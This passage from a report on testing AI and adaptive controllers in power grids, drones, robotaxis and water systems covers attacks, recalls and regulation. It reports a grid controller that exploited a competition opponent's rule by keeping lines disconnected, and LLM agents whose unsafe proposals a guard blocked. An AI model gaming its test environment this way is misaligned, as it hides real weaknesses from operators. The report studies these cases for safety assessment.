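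The European project AI4REALNET examined how an agent performs when the grid is healthy but the agent receives false readings. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) altered the inputs of a trained agent on a small grid with 14 junctions. They averaged results over 35 simulated runs of up to 28 days and compared reward, survival time and reward per action with those of undisturbed runs.

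Random faults, such as missing measurements, lasted half an hour on average. Even when a new fault began in 80 per cent of the five-minute steps, reward and survival time stayed above 90 per cent of normal. An attacker that changed readings by up to 10 per cent at every step did equally little harm. But when another attacker learned by trial and error what to alter and when, all three measures fell below 30 per cent. This attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so a plausibility check might stop some of its attacks.

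Counting changed decisions alone would not have shown how much worse the grid fared under the learned attacker. The agent changed about 27 decisions in 1,000 at the 80 per cent fault rate and about 53 under the learned attacker. The number only doubled, but the grid's survival was nearly normal in the first case and fell by more than 70 per cent in the second.

L2RPN's organisers knew that agents might adapt to a particular attacker. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), they varied the length of the opponent's attacks from two to eight hours to make it unpredictable, though it still attacked only one line at a time. An entry in the 2026 AI4REALNET competition nevertheless exploited one of the opponent's rules. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the opponent cancelled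 an attack if any attackable line in the region was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested the controller over 764 simulated weeks on their own computers. It faced 62 attacks and kept the grid running to the end in 706 weeks. When the team stopped it from disconnecting lines in advance, it faced 2,378 attacks and completed 679 weeks, so most of its success did not depend on this exploit. But the simulated attacker's rules would not apply to a storm, and disconnecting lines would leave the grid with less spare capacity if a real attacker could choose another line. A reservoir simulator that breaks only running pumps would similarly reward a controller for leaving one idle. The team describes the exploit openly, and a utility could look for others by rerunning its tests with a differently designed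 source of faults.

In the final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 unseen weeks and scored 64.39. Operating cost made up four-fifths of the score and use of renewable energy one-fifth. In the earlier validation phase, the controller had completed only 184 weeks but scored 72.93, and the team had not found out why. A utility that reported only one of these measures would miss that one rose while the other fell.

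This controller used optimisation and short simulations instead of a learned policy. The team had tried learned components in earlier versions, but none brought a detectable improvement. So the 2026 result shows how a competition can test a grid controller, but it is not evidence that a learned controller would do as well.

Language-model agents rely even more on outside protection. In *FLARE* (2026), these agents tried to restore supply on a simulated feeder, a local line that distributes power to customers. A guard calculated the physical effects of each proposed action before allowing it. It rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the simulated feeder. The final state of the grid alone would not have shown how much the agents relied on the guard.

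### Aircraft and drones in flight

Two decades ago, NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight, adjusting the controls as the aircraft's behaviour changed. Software froze one of the movable tail surfaces to imitate damage, and pilots then flew in formation with and without the network. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the nose-up and nose-down response, but that pilots tended to set off a side-to-side rolling oscillation. The pilot and the controller cause such an oscillation by reacting to each other, so a test of the controller alone might not have revealed it.

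*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones in simulation, then checked particular failures in real flights. The software follows written rules, but it has to coordinate its plan with an autopilot and a human pilot, either of which can change the flight mode. The study's fuzzer, SaFUZZ, varied the pilot's commands, their timing, the wind and the quality of the navigation signals. Its oracle, a decision tree that took about six hours to write and another hour or two to correct, checked whether the drone had entered the right mode.

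SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated flights in 248 hours, and 77 ended in failure. The researchers grouped these into 11 kinds. Three came from mistakes in the oracle, one from a fault in the autopilot, and seven from faults in how the drone software changed modes. One fault made the drone ignore a pilot who tried to take manual control during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs where the command came within a second, in 65 per cent of runs with a delay of one to five seconds, and in none with a longer delay.

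The team then tried to reproduce six of the failures on a real drone, leaving out one that would have been hard to reproduce and one that risked a crash. Four of the six happened again, and in one the pilot had to intervene to save the drone. The other two involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross, and in those tests the real drone obeyed the pilot correctly. The simulator evidently represented the geofence badly.

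Six cases are too few to establish a general rate from the result of four out of six, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 22 to 96 per cent. The comparison also covers only the simulator's false alarms, because the team flew only failures that the simulator had already found. Finding failures that happen in the air but not in the simulator would need a separate search. One possible sign of such failures was that the real geofence behaved inconsistently during the flights and often triggered earlier than expected.

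### Which trials retested a changed system

Few of these trials tested a system again after changing it. The drone study tested a copy of the software frozen in January 2024, and by July 2025 the developers had made 889 further changes to the live version. Chambers and colleagues could therefore compare SaFUZZ with 18 months of ordinary development, in which the developers had found only one of the eight real faults. The team's software architect knew of no fixes for the others, so most were probably still there, but the researchers did not run SaFUZZ on the newer version.

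The 2026 grid competition included a retraining step. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used it to compare two sets of lines to keep disconnected. Their controller would adopt the new set only if it scored significantly better on ten scenarios. In the validation phase, the new set scored 16.5 points higher on those ten, so the controller adopted it. On the 208 validation weeks, however, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. In the final phase, the new set scored 4.2 points lower on that phase's ten scenarios, so the controller kept the old one. A significance test on ten scenarios was evidently not enough to show whether even a change as small as the choice of three lines would help.

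The same team also found that its controller behaved differently on two simulators of the same grid. On the team's own computers, the controller updated its estimate of how power would redistribute whenever a line changed. On the competition's platform, the same code kept using the estimate for the original layout because it read from an object that the platform did not update. A utility should expect at least as much trouble when it moves a controller from a testbed to a plant. It can check for such differences by replaying the same recorded day in both places and comparing the controller's internal estimates as well as its commands.

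*FLARE* altered both the grid and the agents. Changes to the grid's layout, local generation and load had no consistent effect on the agents' regret, which measures how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. Changes to the agents had a larger but uneven effect. Removing memory from Qwen 3B, a small model, raised its regret by 0.51, but doing the same to Qwen 7B, a larger model from the same family, barely changed its regret. An operator that replaces the model inside an agent therefore can't assume that the old settings will suit the new one.

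The physical trials provide less evidence of how controller versions differ. The SWaT experiments and the Texas demonstration report no comparison of one version with the next. The cooling trial retrained its controller daily on real equipment, but its energy figures combine all the versions. A utility can compare versions more directly by running every release through the same hardware test set of perhaps 30 scenarios. Running the previous version alongside the new one from time to time would reveal changes in the equipment itself.

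### New facilities without public results

Several US organisations are building testbeds or methods for such tests. In April 2026, CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed to which utilities and suppliers can upload AI models (CESER, 2026). Mjölnir attacks each model and measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and how likely it is to keep working after a failure. Users can compare models under the same attacks. The announcement includes no test results.

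Stormbreaker, Mjölnir's extension for language models and agents, is more relevant to systems that change. CESER (2026), which announced it in July, explains that benchmarks usually change only the model and keep everything else fixed. Stormbreaker can also vary the instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time and measure the effect. A second kind of test makes a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. For the reservoir, this might mean raising demand in steps until the controller can no longer keep the reservoir above its lower limit, then repeating the test after retraining to see whether it fails at a different level of demand. The announcement doesn't include results either.

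STAISYS, a Sandia National Laboratories project, places AI in emulated energy systems and subjects it to simulated cyberattacks. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026) lists the project's goals, which include statistical designs for large experiments, but reports no findings. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, gives performance figures for a threat detector in the same government programme, but none for STAISYS or Mjölnir.

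*TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes plans to test AI-enhanced control on Idaho National Laboratory's full-scale test grid, which can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. Tests there could include real switching and electrical loads without putting customers at risk, although the grid would lack a city's customers and their changing demand. In 2025, working groups had not yet developed the test procedures.

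The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) announced SAFERai.power on 6 August 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. It is a risk framework and a set of assessment tools, not a testbed. T&D World reports that its more than 25 founding members include utilities, technology companies and the grid reliability organisation NERC. EPRI's *SAFERai* describes a planned file for each AI system that would hold its test results, conditions of use, incidents and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. It also separates a supplier's evidence about a product from a utility's evidence about its own installation, because a sound product can be unsafe with the wrong permissions or connections. EPRI plans to publish version 1.0 between 13 and 18 months into the programme and release the full toolkit in 2028.

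## Records from service: fleets, staged releases and accidents

No testbed can reproduce everything a system will encounter in service, so some of the testing has to happen in use. Operators can limit the risk by handing over control gradually. They first run a new version without acting on its decisions, then put it in charge of a few sites, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Incident reports are needed to identify problems these steps miss. The best public records come from driverless taxis, because thousands of similar cars run the same frequently updated software and a US federal order requires their operators to report crashes.

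### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives live data and makes decisions, but the old version keeps control of the equipment. The water utility would connect this week's controller to the real gauges and log its pump commands beside those that last week's controller sends. The utility would learn within minutes whether the new version can read the live data, and within a day whether it stalls or proposes commands that break a fixed limit. The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a fault that affected one decision in 500 at random would have a 94 per cent chance of appearing on the first day, but a fault that occurs only during heatwaves would not appear until there was one.

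Consequences are harder to observe, because the new version never changes the water level. Suppose last week's version follows schedule B, which keeps the water between 3.0 and 3.3 metres overnight, and this week's would follow schedule A. The new version commands both pumps to run from midnight until six, but the water never reaches 4.8 metres, so nobody learns whether it would have stopped them there. The tester can instead give it a calculated level, based on the town's real demand and the water that its own commands would have added. This simulation with live demand would reveal trouble with the new dairy's night demand, but it would miss worn pumps if the calculation assumed full output.

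Forecasts suit shadow running better, because tomorrow's demand doesn't depend on which forecast the utility used.

Similarly, when a safety driver takes over a car, nobody sees what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) therefore counts both real collisions and those that simulations show would have happened without the takeover. It covers 6.1 million miles with trained safety drivers aboard, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions.

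### Releasing to a few sites first

Once the new version acts, its failures are real, so an operator normally starts with a small share of its sites. Suppose the utility runs 40 similar reservoirs. The table shows how long it must wait for a 95 per cent chance of at least one bad day:

| Sites with the new version | Fault on 1 day in 50 | Fault on 1 day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 days | 8.2 years |
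| 4 | 38 days | 2 years |
| 40 | 4 days | 75 days |

A small first stage therefore finds faults slowly, but it limits the damage while people work out what happened. If the utility needs ten days to understand a bad day and respond, the more common fault causes about eight more bad days across 40 sites, but only about one across four sites.

The utility can also compare the four reservoirs with the other 36 on the same days, to separate the effect of the new version from that of the weather. This works only if the four are typical. If none of them supplies a dairy, the first stage provides no evidence about how the new version performs for dairies, just as a taxi release tested during the school holidays encounters few school buses.

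### Rollback

Rollback means restoring the previous version. It can take minutes if the utility has kept the old model and its settings, and it helps test whether the new version caused the problem. If the level had been dipping twice a week under the new version and rollback made no difference, the chance of seeing no dips in the following two weeks would be only about 2 per cent.

Conditions will have changed since the old version was last in service, though. If the dairy opened last month, the previous controller may handle it worse than the faulty one does. Restoring the maintenance-planning agent's model but keeping the notes it has saved since the update produces a combination that nobody has tested.

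Rollback also doesn't help when every version has the same fault. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its cars because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that the recall followed 13 incidents and covered systems dating from May 2022 to May 2026, so there was no recent version to go back to. Waymo instead restricted freeway driving while a remedy was still being developed, according to the official notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. A utility could similarly limit a controller it has doubts about to the hours when an operator is on duty.

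### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It takes the human crash rates from police and mileage records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

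Waymo's published percentages and differences imply the crash counts below. The intervals follow from those counts, treating the human rate as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
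| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. The 88 include crashes in which another car hit a Waymo from behind, because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. In the 2020 record, the Waymo was the striking car in only one front-to-rear collision, which was simulated. This suggests that other drivers caused many of the 88, but the software has changed a great deal since then.

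Other sources support these findings. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal and applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, and reports a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The reinsurer Swiss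 Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that companies must disclose crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

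The figures for human drivers are also partly estimates. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes thought to go unreported. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. Another objection is that a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that the reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, is about as large.

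Average drivers may not be the right comparison, since Britain's draft standard asks for a "careful and competent" driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that Waymo sought a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" when judging whether its system was ready. Waymo's public comparison uses all drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

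### What pooling the versions assumes

Most of Waymo's analysis combines all its driverless miles across software versions, and the company doesn't state how many versions that includes. Its recall filings alone refer to driverless releases dated 7 November 2024, 20 August 2025 and 5 November 2025, and the fleet now uses two generations of the driving system.

Waymo defends pooling miles across software releases by arguing that splitting them weakens the statistics and that recent miles dominate anyway. The second claim is broadly right. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the first half of 2026 supplied 37 per cent of the present total. But half a year is a long time for software that changes this often. At the fleet's recent pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, a release that lasts four weeks accounts for about 6 per cent of all the miles. If that release doubled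 the rate of injury crashes, it would add about ten crashes, and the pooled reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent.

Separate figures for each release would be much more informative. Over four weeks, a release would be expected to have about 10 injury crashes at the usual rate and about 21 at the doubled rate, and a simple test would detect that difference roughly five times in six. Serious injuries are too rare for this. A release with none in four weeks would almost certainly be safer than human drivers, who would have had about three, but a release ten times as dangerous as Waymo's average would still have an 18 per cent chance of having none.

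Waymo also points out that researchers often pool several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling driverless taxis in the same way can hide differences between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise had a significantly higher one.

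Pooling cities causes a similar problem. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its reduction relative to human drivers is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers crash far more often in San Francisco. The overall reduction could therefore rise or fall as the fleet expands, even if the software stayed the same.

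The company answers most of this by saying that it doesn't use the public comparison to approve releases. It evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria before release and uses the crash record as a later check on that process. This is reasonable, but past success is weakest as evidence when an update changes something important.

### The school-bus recall

An update of that kind reached Waymo's cars in August 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as being in the way and drive on while children were still boarding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety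 Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, gives this chronology:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such cases find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal schedule |
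| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the repair. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a first stage with 5 per cent of the fleet would have taken 12 weeks on average to produce one citation. Not every case led to a citation, so the fault would have appeared sooner, but a short trial on a few cars could easily have missed it.

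The fix stopped the software from putting "don't block the bus" ahead of "stay stopped for the bus", and the new release contained other changes to behaviour near school buses, but violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, a month after the last car received the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 24 violations by mid-January. Five of these came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of the cars involved may not yet have received them. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its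 cars off the road when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

The best-documented later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives this preliminary account. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause.

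So the update may have removed the intended fault while other faults produced the same violation. Some of these may be older than the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May, three months before the release that Waymo identified as the source. A tester who checked only the mechanism in the recall report could call the fix a success, even though the whole system, including its remote staff, still failed the outcome-based criterion that a car must not pass a stopped school bus.

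On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fix worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

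Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents happened in those nine weeks and 60 in the following year. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly average would have dropped from 4.4 to 1.2. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden in the published filing, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. A lack of citations also doesn't prove that there were no violations, since a citation requires a camera or a witness.

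### The X-15 accident

Adaptive controllers were in service long before machine learning became common. The X-15-3, one of three American X-15 rocket planes that flew between 1959 and 1968, had a flight controller called the MH-96. This controller adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given input. An aircraft needs a higher gain in thin air than in dense air, so the MH-96 raised the gain until it detected an oscillation starting, then lowered it again.

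On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the pilot lost automatic damping in pitch and roll, but ground controllers kept telling him that he was in good shape. The aircraft drifted off its heading and began to spin.

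The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, its MH-96 adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees a second. The resulting loads tore the aircraft apart within another 17 seconds. Barshi and colleagues conclude that an electrical disturbance started the accident and that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The pilot could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the adaptive controller off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it at the first signs of malfunction.

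The original inquiry put more emphasis on the pilot. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the inquiry listed vertigo as a contributing factor and recommended medical screening for it and a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the pilot's flying during the climb under power. Screening pilots would not have stopped the probe from arcing or the controller from oscillating.

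The aircraft was lost on its 65th flight. By the rule for failure-free testing, the 64 earlier flights exclude only loss rates above about one in 22, and only in conditions like those already flown. Engineers had a better warning than the loss count, because the MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain and had done so in milder form as early as December 1961.

The accident also shows how much a fallback can depend on the person who has to select it. Adams could have disengaged the adaptive controller, but he was dealing with several malfunctions at once and apparently forgot. A utility whose fallback is a manual switch should test whether a tired operator with twenty alarms on the screen uses it.

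### What incident records leave out

Service records are valuable because they include, at their real frequencies, causes that a test plan would be very unlikely to cover. Examples are an arcing probe for the MH-96 and a wrong answer from Michigan for Waymo's prediction software.

But the records arrive late. For an earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo had repaired every car by 26 December 2024 but did not report the recall until 12 May 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). Anyone relying on the public notice would have learned of the fault four and a half months after it was fixed. Part of the delay is unavoidable because engineers need time to find a cause, and part comes from rules written for mechanical components. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software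 that changes over time.

Near misses mostly go unrecorded. The crash comparison doesn't include a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA opened its first inquiry after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and much of the later evidence came from cameras that the Austin district had fitted to all 519 of its buses. The number of known violations therefore depends partly on where the cameras are, and a town without them might report none.

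Records also rarely identify the software version. The NTSB describes the car in the January incident only as running the fifth-generation system, a label that covers several years of releases. The recall report is more precise because Waymo owns every car and knows what software each one had. An operator that buys a hosted model may have no record of which version it was using.

Accidents involving learned controllers are unusually well documented on roads. It is unclear whether anyone has published an equally reliable investigation of a learned controller that failed in a power, water, rail or health service in 2025 or 2026. The lack of one would be weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because failures in these services can go unnoticed. For example, a pumping station has no passers-by with cameras, and a town has nothing to report if its reservoir falls to 1.1 metres and then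 recovers.

The utility can keep a better record for itself. It should log the version in charge, every dip below 2.0 metres and every time the monitor takes over. For each dip or takeover, it should also log the settings, gauge readings and commands at the time. Investigators could plot the MH-96's changing gain throughout its last flight because the aircraft had transmitted the gain to the ground.

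## What regulators, guidance and practitioners ask for

A utility that wants to retrain its controller every week would get a different answer from each authority. Aviation authorities focus on models that no longer change. The US medical regulator can approve a plan for future changes along with the first version. EU law requires a new assessment after only some changes. Cybersecurity agencies mainly advise operators to monitor the system and be ready to switch to something simpler. Most of these rules don't apply to a town reservoir, but they all address a problem its operator would face, which is how to check a system that keeps changing.

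### Freezing the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that have finished learning and do not change once approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap from the same year, also non-binding, calls a model "learned" if it is static in service and "learning" if it keeps changing, and treats the two as separate safety problems.

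A manufacturer can still update a frozen model by training a new one and submitting it as a design change. The reservoir controller, which is locked between releases, would already count as learned. But if every new version needed approval, the utility would have to apply 52 times a year.

The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft approval to aviation law. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with existing approval procedures.

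### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Congress gave it this power in 2022. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can release the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The guidance divides a plan into three parts, which a water utility could adapt like this:

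| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible version for the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Weekly retraining on recent demand, with the same gauge, pumps and level limits |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, evaluate and release | Held-back days, 2,995 clean simulated days, release to four reservoirs first, rollback after two dips in a week |
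| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Days when the monitor intervened could teach the controller that filling near the top is harmless, so engineers mark them |

The regulator here approves a process, and the protocol has to detect the bad versions that the process sometimes produces. A protocol that allows unlimited retests can miss them. A controller that fails on one day in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 simulated days without a failure. If engineers may retrain and retest until a version passes, and every version is this bad, there is a 40 per cent chance that one will pass within ten attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least require the utility to report them all.

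A plan also covers only changes that somebody could describe beforehand. Weekly retraining is easy to describe, but adding a third pump or switching to a different kind of neural network would require a new application unless the plan included it.

### Reassessing after a substantial change

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only to optimise performance or automate a task do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

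The reservoir controller is meant to save electricity, which suggests that it is exempt. But if it emptied the reservoir, the town would have no water for drinking or firefighting. The utility could argue that its fixed monitor and fallback would prevent such harm. It could also cite an explanatory passage in the original Act, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. It is hard to predict whether either argument would succeed, because the new definition has been in force for less than three months.

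If the controller is high-risk, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

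Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Weekly retraining does not clearly fit this exception, because the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas the utility's engineers retrain the controller and install the result themselves. But the definition in Article 3(23) could lead to the same outcome, since a retraining schedule described in the first assessment is a planned change. If that assessment did not include the schedule, the utility would have to find out whether each new version still complies. Because the controller is learned, this requires testing every version, even if only to determine whether it needs a new assessment.

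The exception resembles the FDA's plan, but no regulator has to approve a water controller's plan in advance. Under Article 43(2), providers of the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III assess their own systems, without an independent body. A careless provider could write a vague plan, and the problem might come to light only after an accident.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining the reservoir controller on days when the monitor intervened, without marking those days, would create such a feedback loop. The same paragraph lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but sets no maximum failure rate.

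These duties do not yet bind utilities. The European Union postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The later date covers critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The requirements for AI that the Act covers as part of a regulated product start on 2 August 2028. Article 43 was not postponed, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

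Systems already in service when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers can install further units of the same model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those of a municipal water company, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption gives other utilities a reason to install a controller before December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged, even if it performs badly when demand changes. It is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant design change.

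A utility that buys a high-risk controller and then substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier will have to tell the utility about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. This helps with retraining, because the people who change a system often know less about its weaknesses than the people who built it. These duties don't apply if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

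### Monitoring and reverting

US, Australian and allied cybersecurity agencies published voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators in December 2025. CISA and its partners advise operators to begin on dedicated test equipment, where they can repeat simple tests quickly. Operators can then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, that are still separate from the working plant. They should move the AI into production for additional testing only after "sufficient testing" on those separate systems. Virtual controllers can speed up the work when the tests don't need to model physical effects.

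The agencies also want operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs and to establish a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore the system from a backup. For the reservoir, the known good state could be the last version that passed every test, stored with its settings, along with a record of how the water level normally behaves.

Operators should separately set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The utility might return to its ordinary switching rules after two dips below 2.0 metres in a week. The ordinary rules are a better choice than rollback when a change such as the new dairy has made earlier versions of the AI unsuitable.

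The guidance doesn't mention fuzzing or set any numerical criterion for accepting a system. Its performance figures all come from an example about a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to reduce downtime by 25 per cent, cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. It also requires false alarms to be "rare" but gives no figure.

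CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false alarms with the rate of true ones. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 90 per cent of such faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, and staff might well start to ignore them.

CISA advises operators to keep updating models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment, but it doesn't specify which later stages to repeat after an update. A utility that repeated every stage might be unable to release weekly. A reasonable compromise is to run the short hardware test set on every version and the full sequence whenever the equipment, inputs or type of model changes.

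When an AI system actively updates control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points where a person can intervene. They also want operators to limit AI control that has no person in the loop. Nobody can approve 1,440 pump decisions a day, but an engineer could approve each Monday's version, and an operator could confirm any command to fill the reservoir above 4.5 metres.

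The agencies want suppliers to explain their AI features, let operators disable them under agreed conditions, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. They do not ask for advance notice of a new model version, so a utility that uses a hosted model would need to add this to the contract.

### The US military's test guidebook

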